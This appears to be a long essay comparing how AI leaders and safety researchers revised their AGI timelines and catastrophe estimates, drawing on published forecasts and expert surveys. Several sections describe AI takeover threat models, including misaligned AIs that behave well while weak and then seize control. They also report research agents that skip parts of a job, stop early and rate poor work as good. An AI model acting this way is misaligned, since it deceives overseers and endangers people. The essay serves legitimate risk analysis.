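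On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Companies would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with evidence that they could still monitor their models. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

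This goes beyond what Altman proposed in June 2025, which was to solve alignment before spreading superintelligence widely. He and Brockman now think that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it. On that view, a breakthrough in alignment would lower the risk but wouldn't make unlimited progress safe.

They haven't said where the limit should be. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests, and has promised to publish its own results. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each word, or piece of a word, from ten equally likely options. The measure is convenient for engineers, but language models have predicted text better than people do for years, and nobody has shown how much greater intelligence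 a given advantage in perplexity implies. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in what they can do as agents.

Altman remained optimistic about AI in general. On 1 December, a day after the essay, he told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He expected progress to speed up again in 2027 and called the present a "new renaissance", as Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported. Landymore found it absurd for the head of OpenAI to worry that AI was advancing too quickly, as if somebody else were in charge. The mockery is partly fair, because Altman controls one of the fastest companies and the essay he co-wrote calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

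He replies that a company acting alone can't know whether its rivals are taking the same precautions. OpenAI says September's pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Accepting that disadvantage is some evidence that he means what he says. But the pause was temporary, and a shared standard would also stop competitors from gaining on OpenAI the next time it paused.

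None of these warnings included a probability. Altman's language became more urgent as his AGI date came closer, but the attack, Astra's hacking skills and Amodei's essay all came within about two months of each other, and his statements don't show how much each influenced him. The June warning shows only that he and Pachocki were already worried.

### Hassabis and 2030

Hassabis has a much steadier date. In an interview on the *20VC* podcast in spring 2026, he said there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. He traced this view to 2010, when his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take about 20 years. "I think we're pretty much on track," he said, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

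What he has said over the past two years is less tidy than that.

| When | His words | Years that implies |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | As soon as ten years | From about 2034 |
| January 2025 | "Probably three to five years away" | 2028–2030 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| July 2025 | About a 50% chance within five years | Even odds by 2030 |
| Spring 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By spring 2031 |
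| By August 2026 | "Around four or five years" | 2030–2031 |

His forecast changed most within a six-month period. It moved several years closer between autumn 2024 and January 2025, and by March it had moved at least partly back. No measurement of AI progress explains such large changes in both directions. He was probably answering slightly different questions, such as when AGI might first appear and when it would probably exist.

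Hassabis's dates are more consistent from March 2025 on. Repeating "five years" a year later moved the implied date from spring 2030 to spring 2031, just as repeating "a year or two" moved Amodei's. But The AI Corner reports that by August Hassabis had shortened the wait to "four or five years" and named the year himself, "around 2030". His date has therefore slipped by a year at most, and perhaps not at all. His more recent answers also omit 2035, the late end of his March 2025 range, which suggests that he has grown a little more confident.

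His probability for 2030 also seems to have stayed the same. He put it at about 50% on Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 he said he was still on much the same timeline. "Very good chance" might mean more than 50%, but people use the phrase too loosely for it to establish an increase.

Hassabis defines AGI more strictly than Altman does. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* gives his definition as "a system that's able to exhibit all the complicated capabilities that humans can". Altman's definition requires human-level work in many fields. They could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do next year and still give AGI dates four years apart.

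The abilities that Hassabis says AI still lacks show how demanding his definition is. In early 2025 he stressed invention: AI could play Go at world-champion level, but he doubted that it could invent a game as good, or work out relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. In March he said "quite a lot of research work" remained. By 2026 his list included learning continuously from experience, planning over long periods, better memory and more consistent performance. His emphasis has moved from invention towards reliability, although an AI would still need both to meet his definition.

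Since March 2025 Hassabis has kept his forecast for AGI near 2030, while Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later and then earlier again. His steadiness is hard to judge. It will look wise if AGI arrives in 2030, but large language models arrived and spending rose hugely between 2010 and 2026, and it would be quite a coincidence if the best estimate were still exactly where Legg had put it. Hassabis may be attached to the original date.

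He has been steady about the danger too. He doesn't give a probability of doom, because he thinks a number would imply more precision than anyone has, but he told Fridman that the risk was definitely above zero and probably not negligible. He compares AGI to ten industrial revolutions at ten times the speed, over a decade instead of a century. That shouldn't count as an estimate of catastrophe, because people might emerge from such an upheaval much better off. His company supported Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026. The shared laboratory that Altman named after him has a similar aim, since companies that worked together would have less reason to race.

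### Musk's rolling deadline

In 2022 Musk thought AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, according to Fortune (2022). In 2024 he began to forecast something close to AGI within a year or two.

| When | AI smarter than any one person | AI smarter than all people combined |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | "Next year", so 2025 | By 2029 |
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | In about five years |
| December 2024 | By the end of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028 |
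| January 2026 | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |

Musk made the first and third of these forecasts in posts on X, his social network. He made the second in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*), and the last at Davos.

The three forecasts for 2025 failed. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks predictions about AI, marks the March post as incorrect because no system had surpassed any single human across the full range of cognitive tasks by the end of 2025. The best model METR had measured by then succeeded at only about half of software tasks that take a person five hours. The predicted dates for AI to surpass all humans combined have not yet arrived.

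Musk's forecasts did not define exactly what "smarter" meant. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI forecasts, offered to bet Musk $1 million that the forecast would not come true by the end of 2025, and another executive offered $10 million. According to Gizmodo, Marcus also said a bet would need exact terms, because computers have been smarter than people in some ways for decades. Without such terms, a supporter could point to mathematics and claim that Musk was already right, while a critic could reject the claim as long as AI did some ordinary task badly.

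By January 2026 Musk had moved his deadline back, leaving it about as far away as before. In April 2024 it was almost 21 months away. At Davos, the latest date he allowed, the end of 2027, was 23 months away. The AI Futures Project publishes its old dates next to its new ones, but Musk didn't present his new dates as a correction. With a month of 2026 left, AI still couldn't do the most important parts of AI research without people, so the earlier of his two new dates, the end of 2026, was likely to be wrong too. All six of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the year of his later date. If he is right about 2027, that will be as much because he kept making predictions as because he had foresight.

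At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20%, and on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 he said 20%. Both times he thought a good outcome was much more likely. The two figures are compatible, so they don't indicate a change in his view. He gave both before his 2025 deadline had passed, so they can't show whether missing it affected him. He didn't derive them from a date or a model of how AI would develop. In 2024 he was repeating an estimate by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he said he probably agreed.

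## Safety researchers outside the laboratories

Several researchers outside the AI companies have explained their views in far more detail than Musk has, and their warnings depend on timing to very different degrees. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned, assign probabilities to particular years. Ajeya Cotra of METR publishes forecasts for the year ahead and grades them afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter when someone built it.

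### Greenblatt's revisions

Greenblatt forecasts the full automation of AI research. He currently defines this as the point at which firing all of a company's human researchers would slow its progress by only about 5%.

| When he gave the forecast | Chance by the start of 2029 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | Start of 2033 |
| August 2025, after GPT-5 | About 15% | Slightly after the start of 2033 |
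| Spring 2026 | About 26% | Early 2031 |

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought heavier spending on reinforcement learning might bring unusually fast progress. By August he had seen only a modest speed-up, and even that might have been a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3. He then estimated how long the remaining progress would take.

- AI would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks in about four years, if its time horizon doubled every 170 days.
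- Automating all research engineering would take about two more years.
- Automating the rest of AI research would take another three months to a year and a half.

Together, these give a date between late 2031 and early 2033. Reaching the first stage by the start of 2028 would require the horizon to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. GPT-5 therefore mainly lowered the probabilities he gave to early dates. His probability for 2033 fell by only five points, partly because steady progress in 2025 had made him more confident that the trend would last.

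One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. The objection looks stronger now, because METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by more than half, and Greenblatt found the next few models better than he had expected.

He gives his reasons for moving his dates earlier again in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where SWE stands for software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had beaten his expectations, and then Opus 4.6 beat them again. He also expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. He was most impressed by how well AI did on very large software projects whose results a computer can easily check.

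He had tested this himself with a program he wrote to coordinate many AI agents. He gave it two software projects, each of which would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. They could write and run their own tests and keep fixing whatever failed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. On a hard AI research problem, the same program made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

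Greenblatt concluded that AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected about four times. He admits that most AI research isn't so easy to check, because the experiments are expensive or need judgement to interpret. He also thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its other skills. The evidence that moved him most therefore covers only a modest part of the job he is forecasting.

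Greenblatt estimated that horizons on ordinary work inside the companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly. If Naam is roughly right that the gap is more than thirtyfold at 80% success, Greenblatt's spring forecast is too early.

### How firm his numbers are

Greenblatt commented under the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update that its dates seemed reasonable and that his own fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he corrected himself and said he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, with a slightly earlier date for the Automated Coder and a later one for TED-AI. Thinking more carefully had also moved his dates a little later. He warned that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

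Another commenter noticed that the trend couldn't explain the size of Greenblatt's revision. With a doubling time of 125 days, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in February 2029, about six months sooner than Greenblatt had projected in August. But his median date for full automation had moved about two years earlier. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress, more help from AI in research, and an earlier start to superexponential growth. By the commenter's arithmetic, these expectations accounted for about three quarters of the change, and they are much harder to check than a time horizon.

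The last of them brought him closer to Kokotajlo's view. In August 2025 he had given only a 10–15% chance that superexponential growth would make horizons double twice as fast on average before AI could handle month-long tasks. He reported Kokotajlo's figure as about 35%. By the following spring he believed he was already seeing superexponential growth on software tasks that were easy to check.

The gap between his median dates also makes takeoff look slower than he expects. His median for TED-AI is about three and a half years after his median for "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would be better off firing its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI to follow in only about 1.75 years. The later median is pushed back by possible long delays at each stage, which add up. For example, if two stages each have a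 median of one year and follow an exponential distribution, a common way to model waiting times, the median for both together is about 2.4 years. Subtracting one of a forecaster's medians from another will therefore usually overstate how long the forecaster expects takeoff to last.

In the spring, in *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated the speed-up of research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year. METR's November report implied faster overall progress at Anthropic than he had expected for 2026. By his reasoning in the spring, this should move his dates earlier still.

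### If AI takes over

Greenblatt also estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average across the possible outcomes, and gives a 25% chance that it would make humanity extinct. He counts extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years, and excludes cases in which people knowingly choose to stop existing. He imagines that most of the deaths would come within a few years but that extinction could take much longer.

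These figures assume a takeover, so they don't depend on the year in which it happens. In a 2026 forum discussion, Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about the consequences. Combining the two men's figures gives about a 9% chance that AI takes over within ten years and that the takeover eventually leads to extinction. The expected death toll is higher, at about 17% of the people then alive, because many takeovers that don't cause extinction would still kill huge numbers.

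The 35% covers only ten years, so unlike Greenblatt's figures, it depends on when AI capable of taking over arrives. A forecaster might reach 35% by multiplying a 70% chance that such an AI will exist within the ten years by a 50% chance that it would succeed in taking over in that time. If progress slows and the first number falls to 50%, the ten-year risk drops to 25%, even though the forecaster thinks such an AI is as dangerous as before. A longer delay could move most of the risk past the ten years without reducing it overall.

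### Cotra grades her own forecasts

Cotra's early dates came from a 2020 report that estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, was then 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, mostly because she had thought and talked about the question more, rather than in response to events. Redwood Research reported that by spring 2026 she expected "AI research parity" in early 2030.

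Part of that last shift comes from a change of milestone to research parity, the point when losing the AIs would slow AI research more than losing all the people would. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that a different definition of powerful AI can double or triple the time in a short forecast. She defines three levels, with parity between adequacy, when AI can make some progress with no people at all, and supremacy, when people only get in the way. She applies each level to AI research and to production, which includes the mines, factories and power stations that AI needs, making six milestones in all. Production parity is closer than research parity to what she meant by transformative AI, and her median for it was mid-2032. Measured that way, her date moved about eight years earlier between 2022 and 2026.

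In December 2024 she also made shorter-term forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and public interest in AI for the end of 2025. She published the results on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too high on nearly all of them |
| FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems | Too low; OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after she forecast |
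| Combined December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, multiplied by 12: $17 billion | Too low; the figure was about $30.5 billion |
| Share of the public naming AI as a top issue | Somewhat too high |

Cotra had overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated how useful AI would be in practice, the opposite of what people often say forecasters do. Her revenue error may be smaller than it looks, because she suspects that the survey's organisers gave her too low a starting figure for 2024. Either way, some of her mistakes pointed towards earlier dates and others towards later ones, so she had no simple correction to make.

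In 2026 her errors on software were much more one-sided. In January she expected the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she had raised her forecast to over 100 hours, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

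Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect faster growth. A year-long software project is mostly a collection of smaller jobs, unlike a small bug fix, which five people can't usefully share. If AI can reliably do jobs of about two weeks, one agent could divide up the project and others could do the pieces. She doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Still, she could no longer find a solid trend showing that AI wouldn't automate AI research soon.

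By August she could grade ten more forecasts of what AI would do by the end of the year. She had given five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. She reported in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) that AI had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours and achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple visual novel, but it wasn't close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, which requires reliability and judgement over many weeks. She had thought AI probably wouldn't write a publishable mathematics paper by December. It had since solved more than a dozen open problems, but people told her it still couldn't explain its results well enough for a journal.

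She estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. That doesn't mean AI research is 30–50% closer to automation, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI too. She also relied heavily on two AI models for grading, though she sometimes overruled them.

### Whether Cotra's risk estimate moved

In January Cotra estimated the chances of four extreme events happening by the end of 2026. She put near-full automation of AI research at 10%, AI better than the top human expert in every field at 5%, and AI that could survive and grow without humans at 2.5%. She gave a 0.5% chance that AI would escape human control so completely that even the American military couldn't stop it.

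Other forecasters told her that a 10% chance of full automation by the end of the year seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. By November, people were still directing the research at Anthropic, so full automation by the end of the year had become very unlikely. Its failure to happen wouldn't make her forecast wrong, since she had given 90% odds against it.

The 0.5% covers one calendar year and mostly represents the chance that AI would automate its own research by the middle of 2026 and then improve explosively. In most cases where automated research ended in disaster, the disaster would come after December, so dividing the 0.5% by the 10% to get a 5% chance of disaster would understate the risk. The 0.5% also doesn't show whether she thinks superintelligence is more dangerous than she did when her median was 2040. Her language hardly changed as AI advanced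 faster than she had forecast. She called humanity "utterly unprepared" in January and "profoundly unprepared" in August.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she thought it more likely than not that AI would become self-sufficient within ten years. This matters for the risk because an AI that depends on people to run its power stations has a strong reason to keep them alive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median was 50 years. Their forecasts could differ this much even if they agreed about how quickly AI learns to program, because self-sufficiency also depends on how quickly it learns to run mines and factories.

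After METR's report on Anthropic came out in November, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A simple version of that calculation starts from the fact that AI progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed in about a year. If the same amount of progress doubles the speed each time, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three, and so on, for a total approaching 12 months. If each doubling requires more research than the last, as past research suggests, the total is longer, and there may never be an explosion.

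METR's investigators had looked for anything that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power. They found no significant obstacle, but Mowshowitz quotes them as admitting that their understanding had changed several times and that they weren't confident in it. Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted report. Greenblatt helped with the modelling for her post, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it, so these forecasters didn't become alarmed that month entirely independently.

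### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They mean the title literally, provided the builders use methods and knowledge anything like today's. Their argument has roughly five steps.

1. Engineers grow AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the result and say what it will want.
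2. Training an AI to succeed at hard problems makes it pursue goals persistently, because giving up loses.
3. The goals it ends up with won't be the ones its developers intended. Evolution rewarded humans for passing on their genes, and humans invented contraception.
4. Very few of the possible goals are best served by keeping people alive and free. People use resources the AI could use, and they might build a rival.
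5. A superintelligence would win any conflict, probably by means that people hadn't thought of. Developers would also have no second attempt, since the first failure would kill them.

None of these steps depends on a particular year. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. They present their story of an AI called Sable that takes over the world as one possible path among many, so readers can reject every detail of it without affecting the main argument. The dates in *AI 2027*, by contrast, were part of what made it famous.

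Yudkowsky has long distrusted predictions of when new technology will arrive. In a 2017 essay he cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The brothers flew two years later. If even the inventors could be so wrong, Yudkowsky argued, nobody should wait for experts to agree that AGI is close.

Yudkowsky and Soares have still given some idea of when they expect catastrophe. In February 2024 Yudkowsky told *The Guardian* that the remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two or ten. In 2017 he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan that misaligned AI would end the world before the start of 2030. Caplan paid him $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if it hasn't. He joked that he hoped to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets, so the wager isn't a serious forecast. Soares told *The Atlantic*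 in August 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around.

When Kokotajlo's median forecast slipped in 2025, newspapers reported that he had delayed the destruction of humanity. They could not say this of the book, because it gives no date and its argument does not depend on one. Its main proposal is an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than a handful of advanced chips. On the book's premises, both measures would also make sense in 2027 or 2045.

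But the case for imposing the ban immediately depends on a rough date. Strict limits on chips would be costly, and the cost would grow every year. If superintelligence were certainly fifty years away, governments could reasonably spend the first twenty learning more about it. Yudkowsky replies, persuasively, that nobody can be certain it is that far away, but that is still a claim about timing.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is also harder to test than the AI Futures Project's forecast, because it sets no date. If 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher and nobody has slowed development, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about something and will have to explain what. Only building a superintelligence would directly test Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, and if they are right, that would kill everyone.

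Their premises are easier to test, since researchers can check whether training gives today's models the goals their developers intended. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the comparison with evolution is weak, because developers can watch an AI in many situations and correct it, and nobody did this for humans as they evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system too weak to take over has good reason to behave, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger one would act. That may be true, but it lets them count an AI's attack on a website as a warning while giving little weight to years of good behaviour.

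### What would lower their estimates of danger

If AI progress stalled for several years, Shlegeris would have to lower his ten-year estimate, and Cotra would have to lower her estimates for any particular year. Greenblatt could keep his estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome the extra time but would have no reason to think superintelligence was any safer.

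Cotra fears that AI will automate its own research and improve faster than people can respond, so a slow takeoff would reassure her. One sign of it would be a METR finding that Anthropic's models were still getting better but the acceleration had levelled off. In an interview recorded in October 2025, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, she discussed the companies' plan to have AI solve the safety problem while it is automating research. The plan requires them to use AI labour for safety while competition pushes them to use it to get ahead. If a company visibly moved most of its agents to safety work and kept them there while a rival caught up, that would be evidence against one of her main worries.

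The most useful evidence for Greenblatt may come from the safety research he has been trying to automate. He has had agents do small projects, and found that they skipped parts of the job, stopped early or rated poor work as good. He attributes some of this to mundane misalignment, and worked around it with better instructions and more checking. If later models did honest, careful work without those measures, on tasks that nobody could easily check, people would have better grounds for trusting AI with alignment research. They would still need to rule out that the models were behaving well only because they expected someone to look.

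Yudkowsky and Soares would find that last doubt decisive. Their claim is limited to methods and knowledge like today's, which suggests that very different ones would satisfy them. If researchers could read a model's goals from its internal workings and correctly predict how a new kind of training would change those goals, the book's first and third steps would no longer hold. Researchers could test for both abilities on systems too weak to hurt anyone. Requiring both would set a much higher standard than any company now has to meet before it trains its next model.

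## Whether estimates of risk moved when dates moved

Most of these forecasters revised their dates in public, often with reasons, but few did the same for their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The table lists both. Most of the date forecasts were made between 2024 and 2026, though Cotra's go back to 2020. Yudkowsky's risk figure and Amodei's first one come from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which drew on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, among others. The list doesn't include the date of each estimate or the exact event it refers to.

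| Forecaster and milestone | Earliest date | Latest date | Direction of moves | First risk figure | Last risk figure | Same event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 | December 2030 | Later in 2025, earlier in 2026 | 70% (2023) | 70% (July 2026) | Roughly |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 | 2038 | Earlier in 2024, later in 2025, earlier in 2026 | 35% (March 2023) | Below 50% (early 2026) | No |
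| Aschenbrenner, superintelligence | 2028 | 2030 | Earlier in 2026 | | | |
| Amodei, powerful AI | 2026 | Mid-2028 | Later in 2026 | 10–25% (by August 2025) | 25% (September 2025) | Unclear |
| Altman, superintelligence | 2028 | 2030s | Slightly earlier in 2025 | | | |
| Hassabis, AGI | 2028 | 2034 or later | Earlier in January 2025, later that March, steady since | | | |
| Musk, AI smarter than any one person | 2025 | 2027 | Later in 2026 | 10–20% (March 2024) | 20% (February 2025) | Apparently |
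| Greenblatt, full automation of AI research | Early 2031 | 2033 | Later in 2025, earlier in 2026 | 25%, if AI takes over (by 2026) | | |
| Cotra, transformative AI | Mid-2032 | 2050 | Earlier in 2022 and again by 2026 | 0.5%, for 2026 alone (January 2026) | | |
| Yudkowsky, no fixed date | | | | Over 95% (by August 2025) | | |

Someone whose entry is blank may still have given a figure at some point, but Hassabis declines to give one on principle. Lifland's latest AGI date is probably earlier than 2031, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project published only a range covering all six of its forecasters.

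A before-and-after comparison needs two figures for the same event, one given before the date changed and one after. None of the ten cases fully meets that standard, and only Kokotajlo's comes close. He repeated his 70% figure after postponing his AGI date by about two years, and seems to have meant roughly the same event. Musk and Amodei each gave two similar figures, but did so before their dates slipped. Lifland gave two figures, but for different events. The other six gave one figure or none.

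The same probability can refer to very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade. It also reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance that AI causes over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds safeguards. A cyberattack could meet the second description through financial losses alone, without killing anyone.

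Some estimates also have a deadline, like Shlegeris's 35% for the next ten years, so they depend on when AGI arrives. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Someone could come to that view just by expecting AGI sooner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano's estimate as 46%, but with no deadline, so the two statements don't show whether his overall estimate changed.

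### The Summit survey

Because so few individual cases are usable, this section turns to group surveys. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed attendees about AGI timelines and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median year for AGI was 2033, and the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people.

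Earlier dates were weakly associated with higher estimates of risk. The correlation was −0.25, where −1 would be a perfect downward line and 0 would be no linear relationship. Individual risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, but only about 6% of that variation (the square of the correlation) was associated with differences in dates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so even this weak link could be due to chance.

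Attendees' dates were more clearly linked to their priorities. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards putting in fewer.

The organisers had invited people who already took these risks seriously, which raises the average. A public event at Harvard attracted an even more worried audience, whose mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to a very similar question was 16.2%. Selection can also make the link between late dates and low risk look weaker than it is, because someone who expects AGI in 2070 and thinks it will be fairly safe has little reason to attend a summit on existential security.

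Even a perfect sample would only have compared people with one another, which can't show whether a person's risk estimate changes when their date does. Anna might expect AGI in 2030 and put the risk at 60%, while Ben expects it in 2040 and puts the risk at 20%. If both add five years to their dates the next year and leave their risk estimates alone, Anna still has the earlier date and the higher risk estimate, so the correlation is as strong as before. They might differ on both questions for some other reason, such as how powerful they expect AI to become.

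### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Summit's attendees were mostly people with a professional interest in AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a broader panel of AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also includes superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what they thought in April and May 2026. AGI had to be a commercially available system that

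- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. These dates exclude the 20% chance that panelists would not agree by 2100, whereas a median such as Kokotajlo's allows for AGI never arriving. Including that 20% puts the experts' estimates at roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their comparable median is around 2057. That is more than 20 years later than the Summit's median, even though the Summit's definition also covered physical work.

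The question's wording may make the date somewhat too late, because experts could take years to agree that AGI had arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a related criticism of an earlier question. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress, which isn't the same as estimating how likely rapid progress is.

Different definitions probably also explain part of the gap with other surveys. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that matches a well-trained human on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought such AI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. That standard is much easier to meet, and the survey was small, so the results don't show that experts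 had moved their dates by decades since the spring.

The institute hadn't yet repeated its AGI question, so its panel data can't show whether experts moved their dates when the advocates did. It had repeated one question, about how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. So people who don't campaign about AI also came to expect a larger effect from it, though the shift was small. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

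### How the panel's risk estimates depend on speed

A few weeks later the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the answers for two scenarios. In one, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and in the other it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The middle row, which assumes nothing about how fast AI progresses, comes from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

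| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers are more informative than the Summit's correlation, because the same people considered both scenarios. They thought the risk by 2050 or 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel attributed this to governments and society having less time to adapt. So these experts' estimates of risk clearly depend on the speed of progress. But the scenarios differ in much more than a date, and a forecaster who moves AGI from 2029 to 2031 hasn't switched from one scenario to the other.

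A forecaster could take the speed of progress fully into account and still hardly change their overall estimate of risk. Suppose a panelist gives the median expert's answers, which put the risk by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises the panelist's overall estimate by 10% × (10% − 2%), or 0.8 percentage points, so someone who used to say 5% would probably still say 5%.

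The institute had used the same measure of catastrophe in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster put the risk from AI by 2100 at 2.13% in that tournament and 2.4% on the 2026 panel, so the estimate changed very little over four years of rapid AI progress. The estimate for 2030 rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, which would fit superforecasters thinking that a catastrophe could come sooner but was not much more likely overall. The experts' estimate for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%. However, the institute recruited the two groups of experts separately, so the fall may only mean that the second group was less worried to begin with.

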